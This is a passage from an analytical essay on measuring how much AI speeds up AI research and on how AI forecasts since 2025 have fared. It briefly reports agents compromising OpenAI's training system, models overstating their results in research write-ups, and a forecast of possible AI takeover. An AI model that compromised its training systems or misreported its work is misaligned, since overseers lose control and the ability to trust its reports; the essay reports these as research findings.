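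A speed-up caused by AI can also fade. Cotra points out that researchers would need ever more help from AI to hold the new pace, because easy ideas would run out sooner. If labour were the only input and research staff kept growing 2.4-fold a year, as in Tadepalli's figures, keeping progress at double speed would need the effective workforce to grow by 2.4², or 5.8-fold, a year. Hiring supplies a factor of 2.4, so the productivity boost from AI must also grow 2.4-fold a year. If AI made each researcher ten times as productive this year, it would have to make them 24 times as productive next year. If the boost stayed at ten times, progress would gradually slow to its old rate, even though every researcher was still ten times as productive as before AI.

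To find out whether growth sustains itself, METR or someone else would have to measure the speed-up repeatedly, say every six months, using the same index and attribution method. Readings of 1.4, 1.7, 1.8 and 1.8 would suggest a boost that levels off, while 1.4, 1.7, 2.3 and 3.5 would suggest strong feedback. Two readings would not be enough to distinguish these cases, because both series start with 1.4 and 1.7.

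The measurers would also need to record staff and computing power each time because, as Burtsev pointed out, a company can progress quickly just by spending more. With those inputs they could estimate how much each gain in capability adds to the next, and therefore whether the returns exponent is above 1. They would need to record interruptions as well. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI shut down part of its training system after its agents compromised it, then restricted work on its Astra models, and computing power for training experiments on those models fell by a further 59% in a week. A measurement taken that month might have made feedback appear to be weakening when it wasn't.

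Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted straight-line, hyperbolic and other curves to four measures of AI capability and tested how well each curve predicted data not used in the fitting. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. This method is good for detecting acceleration, but the same curves would fit whether the cause was a new training method or automated research.

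Some evidence suggests the speed-up could continue. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Cotra's headline warning is that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year "if acceleration compounds", but a single estimate can't show whether it does.

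### Can AI invent a training method?

To keep accelerating research, AI will eventually have to do the parts that humans still do. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested one of the hardest parts, coming up with a new training method. The researchers chose a method that humans had recently invented. Two of the models tested had never seen it. The researchers gave these two models thousands of dollars' worth of experiments and measured how much of the human method's gain each could achieve with its own idea. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups.

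Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task, and they had an advantage because they already knew the human method. Models learn about public discoveries in training, so Epoch AI would need a new discovery for each generation of models to get comparable scores across generations.

The comparison is also hard on AI because Epoch AI picked a human method that had worked. Most human ideas for training methods presumably don't work, and a typical researcher with the same budget might also have achieved only a small part of the gain. So the result shows that these models fell far short of a recent human success, but it doesn't show how they compare with a typical researcher.

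In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two research questions from unpublished work, so the agents couldn't have read the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the people who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

Having the original researchers judge the work is a stricter test than an automatically scored benchmark, because a program can run correctly and still fail to answer the question. But the study covers only two attempts, and agents that produced acceptable research 70% of the time would still fail both about one time in eleven. The study is more useful for showing where the agents failed. They managed the programming but did not produce a result that experts would accept.

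METR found a similar weakness in a wider set of tests in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff had models design new evaluations of AI and considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and said the results didn't surprise him.

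These failures are compatible with a 1.7-fold research speed-up because people at Anthropic still choose the experiments. An agent that programs an experiment in an hour saves them a day, even if people had to supply the idea. METR itself reported that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". The failures do make a much larger speed-up less likely soon, because the work AI can't do would increasingly limit how fast research goes.

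### The time horizon

METR is best known for a different measure. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR has skilled people do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records their times. It then has each model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to its success rate. A simple version of the curve is

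p = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. H is the 50% time horizon, the value of t at which p is ½. The exponent b describes how quickly p falls as tasks get longer.

The 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon, and how much shorter depends on b. For a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours, the 80% horizon is two hours if b is 1 and only 30 minutes if b is ½. The AI may finish an eight-hour task in minutes, so neither horizon is the time it spends working.

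The horizon on METR's chart had been doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America. As it grew, METR started to run out of long enough tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They add in the rest of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure."

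The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. So going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A run of short doubling times could therefore come partly from models moving through a range where difficulty rises slowly.

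### Naam's comparison with company data

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (November 2026) compared these horizons with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. He estimated models' horizons on METR's chart from their scores on the Epoch index. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times the horizon for real research tasks at OpenAI and 41 times the horizon at Google.

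Naam also estimated that the best model available on 1 September had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which he puts at 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. If he used the same internal figures for the smaller ratios of 33 and 41, the benchmark estimates were about 6.6 and 6.2 hours. So the ratio roughly quadruples when the benchmark figure comes from the best model anywhere instead of the model the company was using. The smaller ratios are fairer because they compare each model with itself.

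OpenAI's results support Naam's claim that there is a large gap. He took his OpenAI figure from *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 November. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports from the same data that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. If their 80% horizon were 6.6 hours, they should have completed more than 80% of such tasks. Naam's Google figure comes from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, the document in which Google describes the model's abilities and limits.

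However, the size of the gap depends a good deal on the choice of an 80% success rate. A curve that passes through 80% at 12 minutes and 46% at about three hours has a 50% horizon of roughly two hours, about eleven times its 80% horizon. If success on benchmarks falls off more steeply, with b equal to 1, an 80% benchmark horizon of 6.6 hours corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 26 hours. The gap would then be about 12-fold at 50%, compared with 33-fold at 80%. Much of Naam's ratio would come from agents being unreliable at short tasks, which he discusses as a separate problem.

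An average over all research work also hides large differences between tasks. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model.

The two kinds of horizon should differ even for the same model. METR knows how long its tasks took people and can usually check success automatically. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) instead used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task would take a human and to judge whether the agent had succeeded, and it excluded cases where the outcome was uncertain. METR's testers are also new to each task, while a company researcher who knows the code might do the same work in a fraction of the time, so the same task can count as long on METR's scale and short on OpenAI's.

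In an addendum, Naam answers three objections from his critics. One is that the Epoch index may be the wrong basis for the comparison. Fithian's result gives this objection some support, because converting an index into hours is risky when hours track difficulty unevenly.

Some of the tasks may also be impossible. Researchers often ask for things that can't work, such as a fix for a bug in someone else's system. If 15% of requests were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% were impossible, even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon. This could explain a large part of the gap at 80%, but much less of the 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks.

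The remaining objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That could explain why METR found so much acceleration at Anthropic, but not why the same model does so much worse at work than on benchmarks.

Naam's most important claim is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. If real tasks were harder by some constant factor, the internal horizon would be shorter but would still double as often as METR's. Part of the reason for the slower growth may be that researchers hand over harder work as agents improve, which OpenAI says has been happening. The record also covers only four months at one company. But if the difference persists, forecasts of practical usefulness made by extending METR's chart will become less accurate every year.

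### How much the sources disagree

OpenAI's September data are consistent with AI working as a heavily used assistant. By mid-August, its agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Experiments per researcher were at their highest level since January 2025, though researchers also had much more computing power. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, and humans had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI said that research was meaningfully faster, but that the overall pace probably wouldn't increase as much as these measures.

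These results seem to conflict mostly because they measure different things. METR estimated how fast a company's people and AI together improve its models. Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues tested whether AI can do research without people, and Naam asked how often agents finish the tasks people give them. A company could progress 1.4 times as fast with agents that fail at half of their longer tasks and have few good ideas, because people can discard the failures and supply the ideas.

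It is harder to see how the company could progress two or three times as fast. By Cotra's reasoning, its researchers would have to get roughly nine to 25 times as much done. If even a tenth of their work stayed at its old speed, they could get at most ten times as much done, as in Thorstad's bottleneck example. Agents like those in OpenAI's data probably don't take over nine-tenths of the work. So either Anthropic's agents are much better than OpenAI's, or Cotra's reasoning overstates how much help researchers need, or the true acceleration is nearer the bottom of METR's range. Anthropic could help settle this by publishing its agents' success rates on real tasks by length, as OpenAI has done. Naam calls on it to release this kind of data.

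## How forecasts of AI made since 2025 have fared

Outsiders can't check most of the figures from inside AI companies, but they can compare old forecasts with what happened. The writer Benjamin Todd did this in October 2026 for his own and other people's forecasts. He concluded in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) that nearly everyone had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did over the previous 18 months. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, though Todd thinks only slightly. Anyone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done quite well.

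### Todd's comparison

Todd compared written forecasts with the outcomes. Many of the forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a Forecasting Research Institute project that regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Todd joined the panel in August 2025, so he could compare his answers with those of other participants.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
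|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

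FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard maths problems whose answers a program can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming. Todd's forecasts for both were higher than most people's. He expected AI to reach 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, but it came within three points of that score more than three years early.

Several of these forecasts were for the end of 2026, but Todd scored them in October. Scoring early can show that a forecast was too low, if AI has already passed it, but nobody can be sure that one was too high until December. Todd admits that his own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue may turn out too high, but it doesn't count as a miss yet.

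The misses are also less independent than they look. A model that reasons better will usually score higher in maths, programming and long tasks, so one unexpected improvement can push results above several forecasts. Reported revenue depends partly on accounting. Axios (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explained that a widely reported figure for September had counted sales through partners in full.

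Todd's verdict on company leaders seems generous. If a leader predicts that something will take six months and it takes 18, it has taken three times as long as predicted. Leaders also tend to speak loosely, so a scorer has some freedom to decide what they meant.

The ranking of experts above superforecasters has support from an older set of forecasts, though. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions now have answers. Four of them concerned AI's abilities, and both groups had given low probabilities to what happened:

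| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition maths) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Over all 38 questions, however, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Superforecasters expected less change than experts in both fields, which made them more accurate about hydrogen and less accurate about AI.

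Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple methods: assuming no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but even that didn't clearly beat extending the trend. People forecasting solar prices had the same trouble.

Superforecasters, who had been furthest behind, have since changed their minds more than experts have. In the spring of 2026, LEAP asked when AI would reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median superforecaster answered 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

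### Forecasts that were about right

Some people forecast 2025 quite well. Around the start of that year, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the results:

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey ran | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
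| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts were very close on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. The respondents were an unusual group, half of whom expected machines that could do every job better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. Respondents who gave later dates did about equally well on the benchmarks, although one might expect people with early dates to guess high.

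FrontierMath appears in both comparisons with opposite results. The survey's respondents came within a point of the score for the end of 2025. Todd, answering several months later, gave a lower figure for the end of 2026 than they had given for the end of 2025. If one group could forecast the score a year ahead, the score was not unpredictable at that lead time, and other people's misses had more to do with how they were forecasting. (One near-perfect hit out of five could also be partly luck.)

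The same 421 people forecast revenue less accurately. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but this explains only part of the error. Revenue grew 4.8-fold from the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion. Tripling that figure, which was at the high end of the growth respondents assumed, would have given a forecast of $19.2 billion.

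But they overestimated public concern about technology. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did.

AI scores have risen even faster on some newer tests. When Phan and colleagues (2025) introduced *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of expert questions from many subjects, the best model scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, although that model could use tools. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether AI can work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Leading models scored under 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, and by November Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

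These rises are forecasting errors only where somebody had predicted smaller ones, and such errors are easier to compare as odds than as percentages. On ARC-AGI-3, scores rose from 1% to 79% in eight months, so the odds of getting a question right rose from 1:99 to nearly 4:1. That is about a 370-fold increase, or slightly more than one doubling a month.

Suppose odds double every month and a forecast is right except that it runs three months late. It will be about 0.1% when the real score is 1%, which looks excellent, and 11% when the real score is 50%, which looks terrible. By the time the real score reaches 98%, the forecast is 86%, still three months late. Todd blames some of his early errors on a related failure to appreciate that going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

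### Which problems fall, and how many

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the model had been given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them.

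Nobody could have listed those 372 problems beforehand. This resembles trivial unpredictability, except that mathematicians had already stated these problems precisely, whereas MacIntyre's Stone Age forecaster couldn't describe the wheel without inventing it. Popper's argument rules out predicting the proofs, but not predicting which problems will be proved. That is still hard in practice. A problem may have gone unsolved for fifty years because it is very deep or because nobody tried the right trick, and it is difficult to tell which until someone solves it.

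A forecaster can predict how many results a model will produce without knowing which problems they will come from. If the model makes progress on 9% of problems, another 4,000 of similar difficulty should produce roughly 370 results. First Proof (2026) tracks a rate of this kind by giving AI systems successive batches of ten research problems. In October, ProofCouncil, a system that runs on an OpenAI model, solved nine, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven. Both scores were two higher than in the previous batch. ProofCouncil's bill fell from $3,200 to $1,888, and OpenAI's fell from $117 to $36.

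With only ten problems, a gain of two could be luck, since a system that solves 70% of such problems on average would still solve at least nine about 15% of the time. Ten is also the maximum score, so First Proof will need harder problems to keep measuring progress.

Forecasters also misjudged the rate of progress, at least on the hardest problems. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI solved such a problem in September 2026. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by December 2027.

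The LEAP panel also underestimated the pace of AI progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. The panel gave a 20% chance by 2030, according to Aigazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030*.

A single miss of this sort proves little, because things with a 7% chance do happen. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster's mid-year review of ten predictions, describes one made with 80% confidence that had already failed. It reports that Claude Opus 4.7 finished the video game Pokémon Red in May, and that Fable then finished a similar game in about 50 hours of play. Predictions made with that confidence should fail one time in five. But chance is a poor explanation when researchers, panel experts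 and Todd all expected the mathematics result years later than it came.

Todd thinks he went wrong because he expected a bigger gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need new ideas. He had a trend for the first kind and assumed it would carry over only weakly to the second. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did predict the progress in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". But so many people were making predictions that at least one of them was likely to be right.

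### "AI 2027" and its revisions

The AI Futures Project has published forecasts in more detail than almost anyone and revised them repeatedly. In April 2025 its researchers, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, published "AI 2027", a scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its coding and then its research. Many readers took the title as the team's forecast of when this would happen.

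The year 2027 was the researchers' mode, meaning the single year they thought most likely, and their medians were later. If 2027 had a 20% chance and each later year a little less, 2027 would be the mode even though most of the probability lay after it. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives their medians for artificial general intelligence at the time as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. Several newspapers later compared the old mode with a new median, and so greatly overstated how much the team had changed its mind.

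In December 2025 the team replaced its original forecasting model. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) estimates how long three stages will take:

1. *Automating coding.* The model extends METR's time-horizon trend until AI reaches a horizon long enough to replace a company's whole coding staff. It allows for slower growth in computing power and staff, for help from AI, and for the possibility that each doubling of the horizon gets easier. The end point is an "automated coder".
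2. *Automating research taste.* Research taste is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Automated coders speed up the work, but the supply of computing power for experiments limits how much. This stage ends with a "superhuman AI researcher", which makes all human researchers at the company unnecessary.
3. *Self-improvement.* AI now does all the research. Progress accelerates if research taste improves faster than good ideas run out.

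The team runs the model many times with different values for the uncertain inputs, which gives a range of dates. Some of these inputs come from data, and the rest are guesses.

The new model put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one. With Lifland's median inputs, which gave the larger gap, the forecast for a "superhuman coder" (a slightly stronger version of an automated coder) moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of the five years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research along the way. The old model hadn't properly accounted for research getting harder, and it had a bug that exaggerated the speedup from early AI. Slower projected growth in staff and computing power added about a year, including the computing power needed for experiments added another, and changes to various other estimates added the last.

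Slower-than-expected growth in time horizons accounted for only about 0.6 years of the five-year change. Nearly all of the change came from the team rethinking its model, so it is weak evidence about whether AI had become harder to predict.

The third stage changed too. In the old model, each doubling of AI's contribution to research took about 30% less time than the one before. In the new model's median case, each takes 20% longer if better research taste is the only thing driving progress. In the growth equation dA/dt = kA^r, those figures correspond to r of about 1.5 and 0.74, so growth went from faster than exponential to slower than exponential. But the doublings still sped up in 38% of the team's simulations.

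The forecast also depended heavily on the shape of the time-horizon trend. Kokotajlo preferred a curve that grows faster than an exponential. Using an ordinary exponential and leaving his other inputs unchanged delayed the predicted arrival of the automated coder by five years, to 2034.

In April 2026 the team moved its dates earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) cut their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, after METR revised its measurements and tested new models. Kokotajlo also reduced the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

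By August they preferred a different starting point, the amount by which AI speeds up coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, start from a simple formula:

months to an automated coder = D × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Here u is the current speed-up of coding, U is the speed-up an automated coder would give, and D is the number of months it takes for the speed-up minus one to double. Kokotajlo chose u = 2, U = 20 and D = 5, which gives 21 months, or May 2028. If D is 3.5, as Anthropic's staff surveys suggested, the date is November 2027. If u is 1.2 and D is 5, the date is about May 2029. The full model adds the effects of computing power, staff and automated research.

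The team also compared events with "AI 2027" and found that reality was moving at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. An automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of that pace, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The scenario did well for one so detailed, although some of its predictions were less accurate. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. It gave OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months over its rivals, while the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* puts the real lead at no more than about two months. It also had China merging its AI projects by mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened.

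Then METR published its estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues wrote that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, as long as nobody deliberately slowed development much. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would match or beat top experts at virtually all mental work before 2028.

| Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
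|---|---|---|
| Full automation of coding | Late 2029 (in December 2025), mid-2028 (in April 2026) | 2030 (in April 2025), early 2032 (in December 2025), mid-2030 (in April 2026) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 (in August 2026), 2027 (in November 2026) | 2027 (in November 2026) |
| AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental work | 2028 (in April 2025), December 2030 (in January 2026), about mid-2029 (in April 2026) | 2031 (in April 2025), January 2035 (in January 2026), about mid-2033 (in April 2026) |

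Lifland's forecast for his last milestone changed the most. In January 2026 he gave it an even chance of arriving after 2034, and by November he and his colleagues gave it at least a 35% chance of arriving before 2028. None of these milestones has been reached, so it is too early to say which forecasts were wrong, but they can't all have been good guides for planning.

The November forecast used several methods. Extending recent progress in research taste linearly gave the second half of 2027, and extending staff estimates of their own productivity gave mid-2028. Keeping only the full model's simulations that matched a 1.7-fold research speed-up gave a median of February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May moved that date later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 was slower than in most of the remaining simulations.

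The 1.7-fold speed-up in November surprised the team. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large. This is the best example from these forecasts of a large error at a short lead time. But the team may have misjudged how much AI was already speeding up research. If the speed-up was already 1.5-fold in August and the team believed it was 1.1, its November forecast would have been too low even if it had predicted the growth in between correctly. The 1.7 figure is also inferred from METR's judgement, and the true speed-up could be low enough that the forecast was not wrong.

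### Other revisions, and the sceptics

Paul Christiano had long argued for a gradual takeoff, but Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within six to 12 months, and wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Christiano, now expects superintelligence by 2030.

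Mowshowitz agrees that forecast dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks many people were catching up with what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. If he is right, the sudden change in forecasts was larger than the change in the evidence.

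Most experts gave dates far from these when LEAP asked them in the spring. Assuming AI would match strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work this century, the median expert expected it to do so in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Both groups were forecasting when most of the panel would agree that such AI existed at a reasonable cost, which could be some time after it first existed in a laboratory.

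In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updated strongly towards expecting automated research sooner, but only moderately towards expecting it to cause an intelligence explosion.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) is less comfortable with METR's findings after first endorsing them. Tadepalli's most basic objection is that METR measured AI research, so its report can't show that an AI that excels at research will soon excel at everything else. Other fields may need data that is slow to collect.

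Another objection is that the computing power Anthropic uses for experiments may have grown faster than usual. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation for the acceleration, but not faster growth in experimental compute, and a company has good reason to give its researchers more of it when they become more productive. If experimental compute grew at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast, according to one model. That is about 31% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, so AI would account for at most 69% of the acceleration, rather than METR's 80%. This would lower the research speed-up only slightly, from about 1.7 to 1.6. Tadepalli expects experimental compute to have mattered more than that, roughly as much as AI's help.

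Tadepalli also finds staff estimates of their own speed-up implausible. If AI made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues to keep the best current AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2, an older model. That implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times, but it leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave.

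Google DeepMind's recent progress is weaker evidence. Tadepalli argues that DeepMind could hardly have caught up with OpenAI and Anthropic using weaker internal models if AI's help determined which company leads. DeepMind's newest public models are competitive, but Tadepalli concedes that its internal models may still be behind.

### A steady bias or a growing error

A run of forecasts that are all too slow doesn't by itself show substantive unpredictability. Suppose that two years in a row, forecasters expect AI's time horizon to triple within the year and it grows sixfold. Both forecasts are too low by a factor of two, so doubling them would have corrected the error. If the forecasts were instead wrong by a factor of two, then four, then ten, no fixed correction would work. A proper test needs the same kind of people to forecast the same quantity at the same lead time, year after year.

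Nobody has run that test for long enough, but METR's time horizon allows a rough version. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the horizon's doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Extending the 2024 rate through 2025 would have given 3.9-fold growth instead of 6.5-fold, which is 40% too low. Extending the 2025 rate through 2026 also gives 6.5-fold growth, which is 19% below the eightfold growth implied by the four-month doubling time that Kokotajlo estimated in April. The error therefore shrank even though progress sped up.

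This result depends on the estimates used. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a doubling time of roughly 3.5 months for 2025. With that figure, the first forecast is too low by a factor of 2.7 and the second is about 35% too high, so the error changes direction but still doesn't grow. But if Naam's estimate of 26.7 hours for the best model's 80% horizon in September is right, LEAP's experts were much further off. Only a few months earlier, they had forecast 3.4 hours for the end of 2026.

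Revenue forecasts also show no sign of a growing error, though the comparison is rough. The AI Digest survey's forecast for the end of 2025 was too low by a factor of 1.9. Superforecasters expected $90 billion from OpenAI and Anthropic combined by the end of 2026. Fortune reported about $50 billion for OpenAI at the end of November, and Anthropic was already earning around $65 billion in September, so that forecast was too low by a factor of at least 1.3. The two forecasts came from different people, and their lead times may not match.

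Forecasters were also underestimating AI progress before AI could do much of its own research. In 2022, they gave low probabilities to the benchmark scores that AI reached over the next few years. Todd attributes many of his misses to a single change in the trend. Progress sped up in 2024 and the faster pace lasted, but in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether it would, so he often forecast something halfway between the old pace and the new one. Because the speedup coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, the misses it caused are poor evidence of runaway feedback.

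But forecasts haven't always erred in the same direction. According to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, AI researchers surveyed in 2016 got the pace of the next six years about right overall. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) reports that a 2021 analysis of 64 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus found weak signs that people had expected faster progress than occurred. Greenblatt had thought very fast progress in 2025 was plausible and was somewhat disappointed by August, but several models in a row then beat his expectations. Correcting for the bias found in 2021 would have made a forecaster's errors in the following years worse.

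Forecasts made since 2025 mostly show a bias towards expecting too little of AI, which forecasters can partly correct. They don't show errors growing among forecasts made equally far ahead. The main exception is the November surprise at the AI Futures Project, a single case that depends on a disputed measurement.

Forecasters have seldom been asked how much AI will speed up its own development. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot study in which they were. Even assuming that AI was beating human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, the median expert gave only about a 20% chance of progress becoming three times as fast, and the median superforecaster 18%. METR could find out whether forecasts of acceleration are getting worse by asking the same people the same question every year and comparing their answers with later measurements.
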